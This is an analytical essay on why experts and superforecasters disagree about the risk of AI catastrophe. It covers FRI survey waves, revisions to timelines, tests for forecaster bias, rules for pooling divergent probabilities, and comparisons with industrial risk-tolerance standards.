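In wave 8, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question from the first wave. Panelists placed AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

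| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved nearly twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The less worried side had not moved like this during four months of argument in the XPT or eight weeks in the 2023 project. The LEAP panelists had no debate, only nine months of AI news and whatever they read about it.

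Most individuals still changed their answers little. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, so the same news made some people expect less of AI.

On some questions the superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and if it did, the superforecasters expected it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI had been 14 years later than the experts'. The definitions and the people differ, so this comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it's no longer safe to assume that superforecasters expect slower AI progress than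 experts do.

Both groups still underestimated near-term AI progress. They expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes.

All these answers are about how much AI will matter or how soon, and someone can raise those estimates without becoming more afraid. In the same wave, 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public.

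Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined much as it had in the XPT. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow. If progress is rapid, the forecasts were 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' overall figure for 2100 was 5%. The AI experts in the XPT had said 12%. AI had advanced much faster in the meantime than either XPT group expected, so if fast progress made experts more worried, the newer figure should be higher. The two panels had different members, and the most likely explanation is that the XPT attracted AI experts who were already more worried than the scientists, economists and company staff on LEAP. In that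 case, the difference in recruitment more than halved the experts' estimate, a larger effect than the XPT's debates had on the gap between its groups.

In wave 10, which ran until July 7, the Forecasting Research Institute turned to AI's benefits. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 years after rapid AI progress and 85 after slow progress. Panelists expected average life satisfaction to stay almost flat in either case. Experts who see a 10% chance of catastrophe after rapid progress also expect large gains from it, so they aren't simply pessimists about AI.

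### The revisions of November 2026

The largest recent changes of mind came from people who were already worried. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since April. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

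Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). This put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, after more than a year behind it. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November 10, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

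Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

The AI Futures Project's revision depends heavily on one uncertain number. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation then gives AI a multiplier of 1.2 to 2.4. The forecasters also had a reason to welcome the estimate, because it brought them back to the date in the title of their best-known work. In their favor, they had published the evidence that they were running behind, and the estimate came from another organization.

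At least one open doubter has also changed his mind in response to events, though on a narrower subject. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He reversed his view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), after AI systems took five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest. He had started working with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the new view, but anyone can check the leaderboard.

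De Neufville's question could be answered by scoring forecasts against outcomes, but the disagreement about catastrophe can't be settled that way, and there is much less evidence that events change people's minds about it. The LEAP superforecasters came closer to the experts on how much AI will matter, but FRI's published results don't track the same people's estimates of catastrophe over time. The superforecasters also gave their answers on AGI six months before METR's estimate, so those answers can't show whether the news that changed Kokotajlo's view would change theirs.

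## How much source bias survives

FRI's forecasters argued for weeks or months under agreed rules, and in the XPT they could win prizes for accuracy, yet their final estimates were far apart. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the XPT gap might exist because the superforecasters didn't know enough about the subject or because the experts were biased toward overestimating the risks. We can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the gap, but there is some evidence in how FRI recruited the forecasters and in what they said would change their minds.

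### Choosing people because they disagree

For the 2023 project, FRI wanted people who disagreed but would collaborate well, so it chose skeptics who had answered below 1% in the XPT and concerned participants it expected to answer above 10%. To find the concerned group, FRI started with names from its funder, Open Philanthropy, and then looked more widely, including at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, Open Philanthropy staff had recommended or approved the domain experts in the concerned group.

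Open Philanthropy also helped choose the skeptics' reading. Its main author, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and commented on FRI's report. A funder that close to one side could bias a study, and here the bias seems most likely to have made the skeptics more worried, but their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The choice of concerned participants is a bigger problem. FRI wanted people who could present the case for concern clearly, and someone who joins as an advocate may find it harder to abandon that case than a researcher with no such role.

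FRI could use these groups to study whether opponents persuade each other, but not to estimate what experts in general believe, because it had decided in advance how many people would hold each view. Karger says the project "accentuated that disagreement".

The median of the 22 starting estimates was 3.5%, halfway between the highest estimate among the skeptics (3%) and the lowest in the concerned group (4%). Because the groups were the same size and their estimates didn't overlap, the median had to fall between them, whatever most of the members thought. It could be mistaken for an expert consensus because it is close to the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction. If FRI had invited 12 skeptics and 10 concerned participants, the median would probably have been 3% or less. The mean of the same 22 estimates was about 14.5%. By the end of the project the median had fallen to 2.2%,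 but only because the highest skeptic estimate was now 2% and the lowest concerned estimate was 2.4%.

Choosing people for extreme answers can also create false convergence. An extreme answer may partly reflect a careless guess or a passing mood, so the same people tend to give milder answers when asked again. FRI reduced this problem by collecting new estimates at the start of the 2023 project, so any drift since the XPT doesn't count as movement during the debate. Some drift may have happened, since one skeptic started at 3% despite the 1% limit, but the new question also counted an unrecoverable collapse, which could explain the higher figure.

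FRI didn't sort people by their views when it recruited for the XPT, but those views could still have affected who chose to take part. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who had made a career of studying existential risk at think tanks. An AI researcher who agrees to spend four months forecasting extinction is also probably more interested in it than most colleagues are. Superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby or a job, so their decision to join is weaker evidence of their views on AI. Experts on LEAP's broader panel later gave an AI catastrophe less than half the probability that the XPT experts did.

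Generalist forecasters don't all agree with the superforecasters either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a later version, reports that Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average as of March 2026. In the XPT, the experts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. The Metaculus figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the question is slightly broader. Even so, an outsider looking for "the forecasters' view" would get very different numbers depending on which forecasters they asked.

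### Would other superforecasters have changed their minds?

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary disagreed about what the skeptics' steadiness proves. One, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT but not the 2023 project, thought it counted heavily against the concerned group. If careful people with good records spend many hours on a long, informal argument and still find it weak, he said, its supporters should doubt it too. A participant in the 2023 project replied that FRI had picked these superforecasters because they were skeptical. Failing to convince them is much weaker evidence than failing to convince superforecasters chosen at random.

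The first commenter conceded this but pointed to the XPT, where the superforecasters were closer to a random sample and hadn't changed their estimates either. He thought the less skeptical ones would probably have kept their estimates in 2023 as well. One of the two domain experts in the skeptical group partly agreed. The expert said that the skeptics had to start low, but that they didn't raise their estimates even by a few percentage points after seeing flaws in their earlier reasoning, though they could have.

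Suppose each of the 11 skeptics had an independent 20% chance of ending the project above 5%. The chance that none would do so is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%. None ended above 2%, so for people like these the true chance was probably lower than 20%. But the skeptics had already stayed below 1% through four months of argument in the XPT, and FRI's recruitment rule excluded any superforecaster whom those arguments had convinced.

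The XPT had the more representative superforecasters, but many of its discussions were slow and shallow. The 2023 project had much better discussions, but with people who had already rejected the case for concern once. A representative group of superforecasters might still change their forecasts after a long, well-run debate, but the two results together make that less likely than it seemed after the XPT alone.

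### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the XPT superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would reach 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe had halved.

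| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | VOI, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Skeptical | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Skeptical | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |

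The concerned group would revise its estimates somewhat if superforecasters changed their minds, but the median skeptic wouldn't respond to a change of mind among alignment researchers. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all, and the other two would become less worried. That question would also widen the disagreement between the two groups more than any other question due by 2030. The concerned group thought both changes of mind considerably more likely than the skeptics did.

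These answers could be a sign of group loyalty, since people often adopt the views of those they identify with and risk losing friends or standing if they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues call this normative influence, but think the answers more likely reflect whose reasoning people trust. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something important has probably happened that you would expect to find convincing too, while people whose reasoning you distrust might change their minds for reasons you would find as weak as their present ones. The skeptic Gus said of the alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me".

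The numbers give some support to this second reading. If the superforecasters' median rose to at least 5%, a skeptic who simply followed them would also go to at least 5%, but the median skeptic would go only to 1%. The concerned group would cut its median to 6%, a bigger reduction than the researchers would need to make for the question to resolve as yes. Both groups seem to have thought about what such a change would reveal rather than planning to copy it. Some individuals look more like followers than these medians suggest. Riley, in the concerned group, would go from 30% to 15% because the researchers had halved their estimate.

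It's harder to justify the skeptics' zero. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that someone assigns to the crux in a world that is heading for catastrophe. With *c* as the chance of the crux, *u* as the current estimate of catastrophe and *u*₁ as the estimate if the crux happens, it is

*c* × *u*₁ / *u*

Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates. In a world with a catastrophe, that chance is 20% × 15% / 30%, or 10%. In a world without one, it is 20% × 85% / 70%, or about 24%. Riley therefore thought the researchers' opinions were informative, since they would be more than twice as likely to halve their estimates if no catastrophe was coming. For a skeptic who wouldn't update at all, *u*₁ equals *u* and the two chances are the same. Taken literally, such a skeptic believes that specialists in AI alignment are equally likely to become less worried whether or not a catastrophe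 is coming.

Probably few people believe that. Participants spent about ten minutes on the question, and someone already at 0.1% may not bother to report a fall to 0.08%. FRI also asked skeptics about news that agreed with them. It didn't ask what they would do if the same researchers became much more worried, which would have been a better match for the question about superforecasters.

Superforecasters' track records give the skeptics a reason to trust them, but those records mostly cover short-range questions about geopolitics. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT, it found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate. One participant in the 2023 project said that several concerned members had records on those short-range questions at least as good as the skeptics'. If track records were all that mattered, those members should have had some influence on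 the skeptics, who barely changed their estimates. The records may justify giving superforecasters somewhat more credence, but not dismissing alignment researchers entirely.

Relying mainly on one's own group causes trouble even when the trust is reasonable. If every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to move, the median can't move. The members' opinions also become less independent. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the mean of *n* estimates is only as reliable as that of

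*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 11 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8. A panel of 11 who all trust the same sources may deserve little more weight than two people who came to their views separately.

Some of the cruxes also relied on judges linked to one side. A panel of top superforecasters would decide the skeptics' second most informative question, which asked whether a technology capable of killing everyone would exist by 2100. Experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether anyone had found a solution to alignment. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a question makes a poor crux if its answer depends on people who clearly belong to one side.

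### Who has more to lose

The superforecaster who commented on the project also argued that the two sides' motives are far from equal, while accepting that superforecasters might have some biases of their own. In the commenter's view, AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, and stories of salvation and damnation give people a "quasi-religious sense of meaning". A superforecaster, by contrast, has little to lose by deciding that the risk is 2% or 3% instead of one in 1,000.

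Six of the concerned group's 11 members lowered their estimates and none raised them, which is evidence against the argument that motivated belief kept those estimates high. The argument is plausible, because someone who has spent ten years on a danger, and whose friends and employer all take it seriously, would find it painful to conclude that it is negligible. But if such attachments were keeping the estimates high, the concerned group should have been the one that refused to change its estimates.

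The concerned group was willing to lower its estimates, but mostly for reasons that were easy for it to accept, which makes the change less reassuring. Half of those who lowered their estimates cited growing attention to AI from governments and the public, which a campaigner can welcome because it suggests that the warnings were right and are working. Only two gave a reason that weakened the original case for concern.

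AI safety researchers may also have less at stake than the argument assumes. The same commenter noted that a one in 1,000 chance of extinction would justify spending far more on AI safety than the world does now, so a researcher could adopt the skeptics' estimate and still have a good reason to do the work. The work would seem somewhat less urgent, and the researcher might lose some standing among colleagues who treat a high estimate as a sign of commitment.

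Superforecasters have reputations to protect too. People trust them because they don't get carried away, and the skeptics had put their low estimates on record in 2022. A skeptic who went from 0.1% to 10% would be admitting that their earlier estimate was off by a factor of 100 on one of the tournament's main questions. Superforecasters have also learned from years of scored forecasts to expect slow change. Even without an ulterior motive, that habit would produce a systematic error if AI turned out to be an exception. Blake, a skeptic, complained that the concerned side spends too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", but superforecasters are also a small community and could face the same complaint.

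The groups may also differ in temperament. FRI noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and wrote more emails, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Nobody in the project took a personality test, so these are only impressions. If these impressions are right, some people may take strange futures seriously more readily than others, regardless of what they stand to gain.

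Disagreement can also last without bias. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same prior probabilities can't disagree once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other is rational, and knows that the other knows all this. FRI's participants knew each other's estimates, but the theorem doesn't apply unless they also started from the same priors, an assumption that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls problematic.

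People with different priors can respond correctly to the same evidence and remain far apart. Bayes' theorem says that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The skeptics' final median of 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, and the concerned group's 20% is odds of 0.25. Suppose both groups see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, and agree about it completely. The skeptics should go to about 1.2% and the concerned group to about 71%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, although nobody has made a mistake. The skeptics would need evidence with a ratio of about 208 to reach the concerned group's current 20%.

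Different priors therefore explain how honest people could have gone through the whole project and changed their minds so little. These people may still have been biased, because bias can affect which prior someone chooses. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what humans did to other animals. If people chose those starting points partly because their colleagues used them, their priors already reflect their colleagues' influence, and reasoning correctly from those priors won't remove it.

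### Does knowledge make experts worry?

AI researchers disagree among themselves as much as FRI's groups did. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists public estimates of zero from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun and Hinton shared a prize for their work on deep learning, so a difference in technical ability is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

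Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that experts' risk estimates may depend on how well they know the safety arguments. Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Those least familiar with them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If learning the arguments makes people worry, a low estimate from an eminent AI researcher may only mean that the researcher hasn't studied the question.

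Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers are worried about catastrophe before reading anything about it, and 80% of them then study AI safety, compared with 10% of the other 900. Of the 170 who studied it, 80 are worried (47%), compared with 20 of the 830 who didn't (about 2%). A survey would show a strong correlation between knowledge and concern, even though the reading had no effect on anyone.

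FRI's 2023 project is a rough test of these two explanations. Skeptics learned more about the subject and then gave new estimates, but their median hardly changed. That counts against the idea that ignorance explains most low estimates, at least among forecasters. It counts less against Field's explanation for AI researchers, many of whom may never have spent even an afternoon on the subject, whereas XPT participants debated it for four months.

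In the experiments on paying partisans for accuracy, the people who knew most about politics gave the most slanted answers when they weren't paid.

### Testing for bias

Asking people why they disagree won't reveal whether they are biased. In a survey in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars whose beliefs hadn't shifted after a joint project cited strong evidence for their original hypothesis. Biased and unbiased scholars would both say that. Researchers need comparisons in which bias and honest disagreement would produce different results.

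Researchers could compare people who know the same amount but have different stakes. They could give AI safety staff and other machine-learning engineers the same test on the arguments, match people with equal scores, and see whether the safety staff, whose salaries depend on the danger, give higher risk estimates. They could do the same for company staff with and without shares in an AI developer. A gap would suggest bias, but it could also arise because worried engineers are more likely to apply for safety jobs. Tracking people's estimates before and after they change jobs would help, though some may leave AI safety because they have stopped worrying.

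Random assignment avoids this problem. Psychologists have used it to study the courtroom version of the question by randomly assigning forensic experts to the prosecution or the defense. An experiment on AI risk could give people with no settled view the same reading, randomly assign them to prepare the case for high or low risk, and then ask for their private estimates. This would measure the loyalty that forms in a few days. Loyalty that builds up over a career is probably stronger, but researchers can't measure it this way because they can't randomly assign careers.

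Another option is to hide who wrote an argument. FRI's report uses aliases, but participants in the 2023 project met their opponents in video calls and knew which side those opponents were on. In a blind test, readers would see the same argument with different authors' names, or with none, and report their estimates before and after reading it. A skeptic who changes their estimate only when the argument carries a superforecaster's name is responding to the source.

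Studies on other subjects have examined whether the messenger matters. Conversations with an AI system that gives people evidence against their particular conspiracy theory can lastingly weaken their belief in it. This may be because people are less suspicious of an AI, which seems to belong to neither political party. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human, which suggests that much of the effect came from the evidence. The finding doesn't show how people would react to a messenger from a rival camp, which is what matters in the dispute about AI.

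*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports a contrary result. When people in an online debate believed that their opponent was an AI, the odds that they moved further toward the opponent's view were 37% higher (plausible range 3% to 83%) than when they believed it was a human. The researchers point out that this is only a correlation. People who agreed with an opponent may have decided afterwards that it was an AI.

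The same experiment shows why a blind test would be difficult. When the opponent was GPT-4, people correctly identified it about three times in four, probably because of its writing style. The source of an argument about AI risk would be at least as easy to identify, because a text that discusses instrumental convergence probably comes from the concerned side and one that starts with base rates probably comes from a skeptic. Researchers would have to rewrite all the arguments in a common style and check that readers could no longer guess the source.

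A difference between named sources wouldn't prove loyalty to a camp, since it is sensible to pay more attention to people with good records. A better experiment would show skeptics the same argument, attributed either to a superforecaster or to an alignment researcher with an equally good forecasting score. If they still discounted the researcher, a record of accuracy couldn't be the reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual level of significance, the experiment would need about 175 readers for each version, many more than the 22 people in FRI's two groups in 2023.

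FRI has also proposed checking whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If its members do so in disputes where they have no stake, their view of AI probably comes from a general way of thinking rather than attachment to a cause. The test could also be applied to skeptics, since someone who demands real-world evidence of AI's dangers but accepts forecasts of its benefits based on theory alone is applying an inconsistent standard. FRI also wants to know whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast less accurately, which would help show whose way of thinking works better.

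The conditional forecasts from 2023 could provide one more test of bias. Most of the cruxes will have resolved by the end of 2030, and FRI could then ask the same 22 people for new estimates. Honest forecasters will often update differently than they said they would, because so much else will have happened, but they should do so about equally often whether the news suits their side or not. Biased forecasters will tend to update as they said they would after welcome news and find excuses not to after unwelcome news. FRI has noticed one departure so far, in which a few concerned participants found policy news more reassuring than they had said they would, and it doesn't fit the pattern of bias well.

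## Acting on two estimates that do not converge

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can tell which of FRI's two groups was right. At the end of the 2023 project, the concerned group's median was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The simplest compromise is the arithmetic mean, which is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which is about 1.7%. Both methods weight the two groups equally, but the arithmetic mean is about six times higher.

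### Two ways to pool

The arithmetic mean is (20% + 0.12%)/2, or 10.06%. To use the other rule, turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.25 and 0.0012. Then multiply the odds, take the square root, and turn the result back into a probability:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173

0.0173 / (1 + 0.0173) = 1.7%

The groups' starting medians would have given an arithmetic mean of 12.6% and a geometric mean of 1.8%. Over the eight weeks of the project, the arithmetic mean fell by a fifth and the geometric mean by a twentieth, and participants attributed some of that change to outside news rather than the debate. Switching from one mean to the other changes the combined estimate much more than the eight weeks did.

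*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean over averaging log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. If one source is right, the other adds nothing, and you can't tell which is which, you have a 50% chance of facing a 20% risk and a 50% chance of facing a 0.12% risk, so the overall risk is 10.06%. The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose three experts assess three outcomes, one of which must happen, and each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%.

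The weights don't have to be equal. Track records would be a natural basis for them, but experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions FRI could score. Even someone who gives the concerned group only a 5% chance of being right gets a combined estimate of (5% × 20%) + (95% × 0.12%), or about 1.1%.

The geometric rule has the advantage when new evidence arrives, because its result doesn't depend on whether the groups' estimates are updated before or after they are combined. Suppose both groups agree that a finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Taking the arithmetic mean of their estimates and then updating it raises it from 10% to 53%, while updating each estimate and then taking the mean gives 36%. The geometric rule gives 15% in either order. FRI used this rule to combine two people's forecasts of a crux, and Rosenberg and colleagues explain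 that they regard probabilities as more multiplicative than additive.

A commenter under *Average probabilities, not log odds* pointed out that medians and averaged log odds have consistently beaten averaged probabilities on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. The commenter also simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Experts who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better.

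FRI's groups don't fit that simulation well. They had spent weeks on each other's arguments and disagreed mainly about whether survival or extinction was the default. The skeptic who kept multiplying a tiny estimate by ten admitted to having almost no logic for the size of the change, so the most extreme estimates weren't based on the best information. The arithmetic mean suits a dispute between rival worldviews better, especially for estimating expected harm. But the resulting 10% still depends on giving the groups equal weight, which nothing in the project justified.

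### How one extreme report can take over

The lowest starting estimate among the skeptics was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. The table shows the result of pooling that estimate, or some other figures, with an opposing estimate.

| Estimates pooled | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| 20% and 0.0000001% | 10.0% | 0.0016% |
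| 90% and 0.12% | 45.1% | 9.4% |

The one-in-a-billion estimate was a typing error for one in a million. Under the geometric rule, that error alone lowers the pooled figure by a factor of about thirty. A developer who wanted a low figure could deliberately add a few zeros. Extra zeros barely change the arithmetic mean, but a campaigner can raise it by reporting 90%.

How one averages all 22 individual estimates also determines whether the participants appear to have become more or less worried during the project. The arithmetic mean fell from about 14% to 12%, while the geometric mean of the odds rose from 0.85% to 1.2%. The rise came entirely from two skeptics, the one who corrected the typing error and the one who multiplied their estimate by a hundred. If the first had typed the right number at the start and the second had made no change, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.16%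 to 0.97%.

Once we drop the two highest and two lowest estimates at each date, the arithmetic and geometric means change in the same direction. The arithmetic mean falls from 10.7% to 9.6% and the geometric mean from 2.4% to 2.1%, though the two still differ more than fourfold.

Trimming can also remove the only person who knows something. In an example from the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make tickets look like a very good investment, so it is better to drop the tenth answer. But suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people calculate that a match is very unlikely, while the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus.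 The numbers are the same in both cases, so any pooling rule would give the same answer for both.

In a large group, the median protects well against a single exaggerator. The typing error had no effect on the skeptics' starting median of 0.10%. With only two estimates, though, the median is the arithmetic mean, and the median of a mixed panel depends on how many people the organizers invite from each side. A safer method is to take the median within each camp and then average the two medians using public weights. This does not remove any bias that the members of a camp share.

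### Using each side's estimate against its own leaning

A reader could treat the skeptics' median as a floor on the risk and the concerned group's median as a ceiling, much as courts give extra weight to an admission that hurts the person making it. If the skeptics lean toward low numbers, the risk is probably at least their 0.12%, and if the concerned group leans toward high numbers, the risk is probably no higher than their 20%.

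To see when this works, divide a reported estimate into three parts:

report = unbiased, well-informed estimate + bias + other errors

The skeptics' estimate is a lower bound on the risk only if their bias lowers it by more than their other errors raise it. The reader therefore has to know the direction of the bias and have reason to think it is large. Both conditions hold fairly well for a lobbyist who is paid to fight AI regulation and concedes a 1% risk.

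The estimates from FRI's skeptics are harder to interpret, because at least two skeptics may have reported more risk than their own reasoning supported. One had answered a step-by-step series of questions that implied a risk about a hundred times lower than their stated estimate, and explained that they had been "hedging up", partly because the date was so distant and partly because they disliked forecasting zero. Another doubled their estimate because most other participants' estimates were higher. If these skeptics did overstate the risk, their figures are too high to be a floor.

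The ceiling has similar problems. A researcher who privately believes 60% might say 20% to be taken seriously. The two medians also don't bound the participants' own estimates, since five skeptics finished below 0.12% and five concerned participants finished above 20%. Both groups could also be wrong in the same direction. FRI's experiment with the public showed that people's estimates of extinction risk can fall enormously when they see a list of rare events, and an error of that kind could make even the skeptics' median too high.

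A government can still test a decision against both figures. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would reduce the risk by one hundredth of its current level. If an existential catastrophe means the death of all eight billion people alive, the measure saves 96,000 lives in expectation at 0.12% and 16 million at 20%. The cost per life is about $104,000 by the skeptics' estimate and $625 by the concerned group's. A government that would pay $1 million to save a life should adopt the measure whichever group it believes.

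The choice between the estimates matters more for drastic measures. If a long halt to AI development removed the whole risk but caused 100 million deaths by delaying medical progress, it would clearly be worth it at the 20% estimate, because it would save 1.6 billion lives in expectation. At 0.12%, it would save only 9.6 million and do far more harm than good.

### Is 0.12% negligible?

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk believe it is negligible or believe that people may ignore a non-negligible risk. Many of FRI's skeptics seem to have believed neither. One called the overall risk low at a glance "but far too high considering the stakes". Blake called even a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity "too damn high", and the skeptics' median estimate for a disaster on that scale was 1%.

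But 1% is eight times the skeptics' median for existential catastrophe, and people call many risks too high. Industrial safety rules offer a more independent standard. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how HSE divides risks into three regions. Some risks are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE developed this framework for nuclear power, and according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, respondents to its consultation accepted that the framework could apply to any industry.

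Risktec lists the limits that hazardous industries generally use around the world. The highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. For the public, a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable.

The skeptics' estimate of 0.12%, spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, is about 1 in 64,000 a year. That is 16 times the broadly acceptable level and about a sixth of the highest tolerable level. If AI were a chemical plant, this would put it in the middle region, where the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions cost too much. The concerned group's 20% is roughly 1 in 350 a year, nearly three times the higher limit for workers.

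The broadly acceptable level works out to about 0.008% by 2100, and nine of the 11 skeptics gave final estimates above it. The other two estimated 0.0001%, far below that level, so they could call the risk negligible without contradicting themselves.

These limits apply to one person's chance of dying, and regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The British limit for an accident that could kill 50 or more people is once in 5,000 years. The skeptics' estimate of the catastrophe's frequency is about 13 times lower than that limit, but the catastrophe would kill 160 million times as many people.

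One weakness of the comparison is that engineers can estimate how often valves and pipes fail from records of past failures, while 0.12% is a judgment about something that has never happened. If that estimate is more than 16 times too high, the risk to each individual is broadly acceptable.

Even so, 0.12%, or about 1 in 830, is far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise. A measure that removes only a hundredth of the skeptics' risk still has about a 1 in 83,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The 9.6 million expected deaths at 0.12% are all among people now alive, so the argument doesn't depend on vast future populations. People can reasonably reject a particular measure because it is too expensive or unlikely to work, but not just because the skeptics' probability is small.

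### The case against a single probability

Perhaps nobody should produce a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that probability describes randomness well but ignorance badly, and ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI.

Lohn illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides definitely have no star, so at most four have one, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents what you don't know.

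Lohn proposes that experts report three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and he calculates probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but also how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

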